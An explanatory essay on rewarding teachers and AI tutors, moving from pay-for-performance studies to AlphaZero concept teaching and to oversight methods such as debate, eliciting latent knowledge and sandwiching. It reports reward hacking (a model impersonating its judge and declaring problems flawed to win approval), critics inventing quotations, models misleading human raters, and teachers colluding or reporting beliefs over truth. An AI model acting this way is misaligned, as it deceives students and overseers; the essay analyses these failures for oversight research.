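Carrell and West cite one estimate that only a fifth of a teacher's effect on scores remains after a year, and another that half remains after one year and none after two. Yet teachers' effects on earnings appear when students are adults. Muralidharan and Sundararaman mention smaller classes in Tennessee and the preschool program Head Start as other cases in which test gains faded but benefits appeared later. A delayed test can therefore miss something valuable, perhaps a habit or attitude it doesn't cover.

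Even a reliable link between value-added and earnings might weaken once scores determine teachers' pay, because teachers could then raise scores in ways that don't help students later. *Teachers' Pay for Performance in the Long-Run* follows high school students whose teachers took part in an experiment that tied pay to scores. By ages 28 to 30, these students had completed an extra quarter of a year of university. Their earnings were lower at first, while more of them were studying, and higher later.

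The gains came largely through better high school results, including in a high-stakes school-leaving exam. The students benefited, but it is unclear how much more they understood. Glewwe and colleagues point out that exam coaching can get one student a scarce secondary school place that another would otherwise have had. Coaching for university places could do the same, and would still raise the earnings of the students who got in.

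### When the teacher is an AI

The trade-off between measured and unmeasured tasks also applies to an AI teacher, but the scarce resource is now the student's time. An AI tutor can easily write both a drill and a discussion, but a student who spends the evening on one can't spend it on the other. As in the course with 100 skills, rewarding the tutor for results on a narrow test favours the drill.

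Bonuses are meant to make human teachers work more, but an AI tutor is never absent and will teach for as long as the student is willing, so a reward can help only by making the lessons better. The tutor also doesn't need compensation for uncertain pay, which removes one reason to keep the reward weak. The developer still has to allow for the learning that the rewarded task displaces.

Professional norms are the biggest difference between human teachers and AI tutors. The Kenyan teachers added test preparation without missing more school or setting less homework. An AI tutor has only the habits from its earlier training and instructions, and rewards can override them, as happened when TutorRL's reward depended only on its student's success. EDUARDO's gates partly replace professional norms, but a judge model has to enforce the gates in every training conversation.

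An AI can also try far more lessons than a human teacher can. The Kenyan schools received one set of results a year, and before the first award ceremony some teachers hadn't fully realized that absent students lowered their chances of winning. A tutor that trains on simulated students can get thousands of results a day. Even at their slower pace, people find strange ways to raise scores. Glewwe and colleagues cite a study in which Virginia school districts served higher-calorie lunches on important test days, and another that estimated that 4% to 5% of elementary school teachers in Chicago helped students cheat. A tutor that tries thousands of lessons is likely to find any easy way to raise scores that its reward allows, and may then use it with every student.

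Having so many students also makes it easier to judge an AI teacher fairly. In Carrell and West's data, a professor at the Air Force Academy taught about 140 students, in seven classes of 20. With that many students, chance shifts the average score by about 0.08 standard deviations, more than the 0.05 that separates a good professor from an average one. With 14,000 students, the error falls to about 0.008, so we could use results in the next course to distinguish between two AI tutors even if we can hardly use them to distinguish between two professors.

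The exam could also cover much more of the course. If each of those 14,000 students answered ten questions drawn from a pool of 2,000, every question would get about 70 answers, and the tutor couldn't know which ten a student would get. Many skills that schools don't now measure could then count towards the reward. Curiosity would still need another kind of test, such as time alone with an unfamiliar toy.

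## Teaching people what a stronger system knows

An exam can be drawn from 2,000 questions only if somebody knows the answers. Schools can assume somebody does, because the people who write their exams know the subject at least as well as the teachers do. That assumption fails when the teacher is an AI that knows more than anyone who could write the test.

Chess programs have been stronger than the best human players for decades. Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero for ideas that human players don't have and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

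### Finding something to teach

AlphaZero can't describe its ideas in words. Its neural network represents each position as a long list of numbers, and its search procedure uses the network to explore continuations. Schut and colleagues defined a concept as a set of weights on those numbers. They started with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves, since the stronger version must have learned late in its training whatever separated them.

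For each position, they compared the continuation AlphaZero chose with worse ones it had considered. Let $z_t^+$ be the network's list of numbers $t$ moves into the chosen continuation, and $z_t^-$ the list at the same point in a worse one. The weights $v$ should give the chosen continuation the higher score at every step:

$$v\cdot z_t^{+} > v\cdot z_t^{-}$$

If the network used only two numbers, and the lists were (3, 1) for the chosen continuation and (1, 1) for the worse one, the weights (1, 0) would work. When many sets of weights work, the method favors those that use few of the network's numbers. For plans that succeed by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed.

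This produced many candidate concepts. To find the ones useful as lessons, the researchers taught each one to a simulated student, an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished version in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. The student learned to imitate the finished version on some of these positions, then took a test on others. It improved much more than when it trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. A second filter removed 27.1% of the rest because patterns in human games could describe them about as well as patterns in AlphaZero's games. About 175 of every 10,000 candidates would pass both filters.

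In one position that illustrates a surviving concept, White is attacking a weakened king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board.

### Four grandmasters

The students were four grandmasters who held or had held world championship titles. Each worked on three or four concepts, usually with four puzzles per concept. They first chose a move in each puzzle without help, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An earlier version of the study, *Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2023), gives the lengths of the three phases as two hours, one hour and two hours. Nobody told the players what the concepts were, so they had to learn them from the positions and moves alone.

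| Grandmaster | Solved before the lesson | New puzzles solved after it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the four participants solved 25% of the puzzles before the lesson and 47% after it. All four improved, but four people and 13 concepts are a small sample. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because whole-number changes that follow this pattern and average 0.85 must have a standard error of at least 0.32 across the 13 concepts. At 0.32 the gain would still be statistically significant, but by a much smaller margin. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

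The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. The players may have improved because they had warmed up, or because AlphaZero's solutions had taught them to look for strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility and reply that players at this level already look for unobvious moves. Their simulated student had a good control, since it also trained on random positions. A similar control for people would have had some players study AlphaZero's solutions for unrelated concepts before taking the same final test. If those players had improved just as much, the particular concepts would have made no difference.

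It is also unclear what the players were missing. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakens Black's king. A queen sacrifice four moves later works only if that pawn has moved. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a blog post on the chess site Lichess, points out that a player might know the idea but reject the move after overlooking something later in the sequence. The lesson may then have improved the players' sense of where to calculate, which is useful but isn't a new concept.

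The test counted a move as correct if it matched AlphaZero's, so it measured agreement with the teacher. That agreement is worth something in chess because the teacher's skill can be checked. A teacher with bad plans would lose games, and anybody can play out a position to see who wins. According to the 2023 version, the researchers checked AlphaZero's evaluations by having it play against itself. However, they didn't restrict the puzzles to positions with one clearly best move, so a player may have lost points for a move that was just as good.

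### When approval is the reward

Few subjects have a check like this. Nobody can, for example, play out an economic policy several times from the same starting position. Without an answer key, a developer can only reward the teacher for the student's agreement with it or for a judge's approval of the lesson. Agreement is a poor reward because the teacher gets the full reward even if the student has adopted all its mistakes or learned a private code for its answers. Hiding the teacher's words during the test doesn't help, since a persuaded student remembers the conclusion.

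Approval is somewhat better if the judge approves correct lessons more often than false ones. Let $p$ be the share of lessons that are correct, $a$ the chance that the judge approves a correct lesson, and $b$ the chance that the judge approves a false one:

$$\text{approval}=pa+(1-p)b$$

If 60% of the teacher's lessons are correct ($p=0.6$), and the judge approves 90% of correct lessons ($a=0.9$) and 40% of false ones ($b=0.4$), the judge approves 70% of all lessons. If the teacher raises the share of correct lessons to 70%, approval rises to 75%. If it instead leaves the share at 60% but learns to make its false lessons more convincing, so that the judge approves 60% of them, approval rises to 78%. This persuasion also reduces the reward for accuracy. Another ten correct lessons in a hundred now add three points of approval instead of five, because the judge is worse at telling correct lessons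 from false ones.

In an experiment at Google DeepMind, a model's accuracy fell while its judge's approval kept rising. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each solution by voting eight times on whether the final answer was right, and the reward was the share of favourable votes. The researchers used the true answers only to measure accuracy.

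Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined. The model had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and 30% of the way through training it did so about 90% of the time. It also used authoritative language and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which read each solution and argued against it within a word limit. The critic earned the share of votes that the solver lost. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that result and the first version's peak. The stability is more valuable than the two-point gain in peak accuracy. Without the true answers, developers could not have seen the first model's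 accuracy falling, so they would not have known when to stop training.

The judge in this experiment never learned anything, so it wasn't a student. But a person who accepts a lesson because it sounds right gives the same kind of reward as the judge did.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) had earlier reported that models trained on human approval mislead people. The training reward imitated how people would judge an answer. Afterwards, 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer to a reading question, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each computer program. Training had raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed correctness. In one version of the reading task, people accepted 41% of the model's wrong answers before training and 65% after it.

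Chandna, Fluri and Carroll weakened this result in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They examined the code and found that the model supplying the rewards for the reading task never received the story. The model that wrote the answers received only the beginning, too little to answer about 87% of the questions. When they gave both models the full text and used a newer model to write the answers, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They reran only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the tests with people. They also accept that rewards based on human feedback can encourage a model to mislead.

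The flaw makes the original study weak evidence about ordinary training, but the study does resemble a case where the judge can't check the answers. A judge that hasn't read the story can reward an answer only for sounding right. The comparison is imperfect because the model writing the answers was also missing most of the story, whereas a stronger teacher would know the truth and could choose to teach it. When Chandna and colleagues reintroduced the missing-text flaw but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to guessing instead of falling. So training with a judge who can't check the facts may just fail to improve the teacher, rather than make it worse.

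### Questions with known answers

Developers could reward the teacher only on questions that people can already answer, and then rely on it for the rest. This assumes that a teacher that is honest when people can check its answers will also be honest when they can't.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains how the assumption could fail. In its example, an AI guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. Sometimes it can predict that the picture will look normal because somebody has replaced the diamond and tampered with the camera. People want to train it to tell them when this happens, and they can reward it for correct answers about simple break-ins that they understand. But a system could earn this reward either by reporting what it knows or by reporting what a person watching the video would believe. These answers differ only when the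 person would be wrong, and the training questions don't include those cases.

A teacher could likewise teach what it knows or what its examiners already believe. If the answer key contains mistakes, the teacher earns more reward for the second. When 20 answers in a key of 1,000 are wrong, a student who has learned the truth scores 98%, while one who has learned the examiners' beliefs scores 100%.

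Examiners can find ways to mark more questions. In the diamond example, a trusted person could secretly try to fool the other observers, and the answer key could be written from that person's knowledge of the trick. A system that imitates an ordinary observer would get some of these questions wrong. However, Christiano and colleagues point out that training might produce a system that imitates the best possible human observer. That system would pass the test but fail to report a trick that relies on physics nobody knows.

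Researchers can test whether honest teaching carries over from easy questions to harder ones, as long as someone can answer the harder ones. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael describes *sandwiching*, which tests whether non-experts can reach expert accuracy with an AI's help, using experts' answers as the reference. A developer could reward a teacher only on questions that non-experts can check, then test its students on questions that only experts can check. Good results would be evidence for the approach, though the teacher might still behave differently on questions that are too hard even for experts.

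### Predicting events and behaviour

If students make predictions, the examiner doesn't have to know the answers in advance. An AI that understands inflation better than economists do should be able to teach people to forecast it better. The developer would reward the teacher once the figures came in.

This works only if the knowledge affects something people can observe, and soon enough to be useful in training. Someone could predict every image from the security camera and still not know that the diamond was gone. Christiano and colleagues consider a more ambitious version, in which people adopt whatever model of the world gives the best predictions. They object that the best model might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond or a thief. A student might then learn a long procedure for calculating each image from the last, follow it perfectly, and still be unable to say whether the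 diamond is there. Christiano and colleagues think people might learn to translate such a model into familiar terms by studying it, perhaps within a few years, but they have no general method for recognizing the right translation.

Students could also be asked to predict what the AI itself will do, as the grandmasters effectively were. The correct answers are easy to get because the examiner only has to run the system. The assumption is that people who can predict a system understand it well enough to oversee it. But simulated students in an earlier experiment became good at predicting a classifier just by learning what its labels meant. And someone who correctly predicts an AI's answer may not know whether it is true.

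Rare behaviour is a more serious difficulty. If an AI does something harmful in one situation in 10,000, a test with 500 random situations has a 95% chance of missing it. A student who believes that the AI always behaves well would then get full marks. Examiners could deliberately include unusual situations, but they would have to guess which ones matter.

### Rival teachers

A student could listen to two teachers that argue with each other instead of relying on one. This approach assumes that a false claim is easier to expose than to defend when both teachers know the subject and each is trying to win.

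Experiments with human judges give this idea some support. In one that Michael describes, members of New York University's debate team argued about short stories that the judges hadn't read. Judges were significantly more accurate when two debaters opposed each other than when a single adviser argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. But the debaters could quote the story, and the judges knew the quotations were genuine, so they could check part of what they heard. Michael notes that Google DeepMind researchers who used weaker language models as judges found no such benefit on questions without a text to quote.

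Rivalry can also train both sides to persuade. In preliminary runs without a word limit, Kenton and colleagues' critic won on almost all problems because the judge favoured long arguments. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but may also have left too little room to explain a subtle mistake. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable and raised accuracy, even though the solver's replies relied on capital letters and accusations. In a separate test, a critic rewarded for convincing the judge of the true verdict improved only slowly. It could learn to recognize correct solutions, so its difficulty was convincing the judge.

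Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, compare the ideal critic to a determined defence lawyer and accept that it may lie. Developers would use only the solver's first answer after training, so the critic's arguments matter only for their effect on the solver. But a student would hear both sides and might believe an error the critic had made up. Debate in this form is a way to train a better solver, and using it to teach would require a further test of what the student believes afterwards, which would also need an answer key.

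The two teachers might also cooperate to fool the student, so Brown-Cohen and Kenton propose starting debate training while the models are still not inclined to cooperate in this way. If the models are already untrustworthy, adding a second one may provide no protection.

### What understanding might cost

Christiano and colleagues also raise an objection that would apply even if debate and similar methods worked perfectly. If honest AI assistants helped people learn as much as possible, people would still learn through steps they can follow, such as experiments and arguments. An AI learns by gradient descent, a long series of small automatic adjustments that reduce its errors and don't have to make sense to anyone. There is no particular reason to expect both processes to reach the same knowledge with the same resources.

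One example is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts how proteins fold. Training a more powerful successor might cost much less than training a system that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does. Suppose the successor costs $100 million, and teaching people everything it knows would cost $5 billion. A developer willing to spend an extra 10%, or $10 million, could pay for only 0.2% of the teaching. People and their assistants might then find no mistakes in the answers they could check, while the AI could still exploit facts that none of them had learned.

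This argument doesn't show that teaching will require so many resources. Christiano and colleagues look for any plausible case in which a proposed method fails, because they want a method that works however capable AI becomes. In chess, at least some of the knowledge seems quick to teach, since the grandmasters apparently gained something from an hour with AlphaZero's solutions. But those lessons came from the small fraction of candidates that had passed a teachability test, so they are weak evidence of what teaching the rest would require.

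Another chess program gives some reason to expect that stronger systems' knowledge will be harder to teach, because they may rely increasingly on ideas that people don't share. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examines a network that plays at grandmaster level. The network's early layers encoded human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, which drive its strong play, accuracy fell to between 50% and 65%.

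Overseers may not need to understand everything, though. The diamond's owner doesn't have to know how a thief fooled the camera if the AI truthfully answers "no" when asked whether the diamond is still there. Christiano and colleagues are looking for a way to train AI systems to give such answers, which could take far less effort than teaching the owner how the whole system works. But an owner who can't check the answer has to trust the AI. Understanding the trick would let the owner look for evidence of it.
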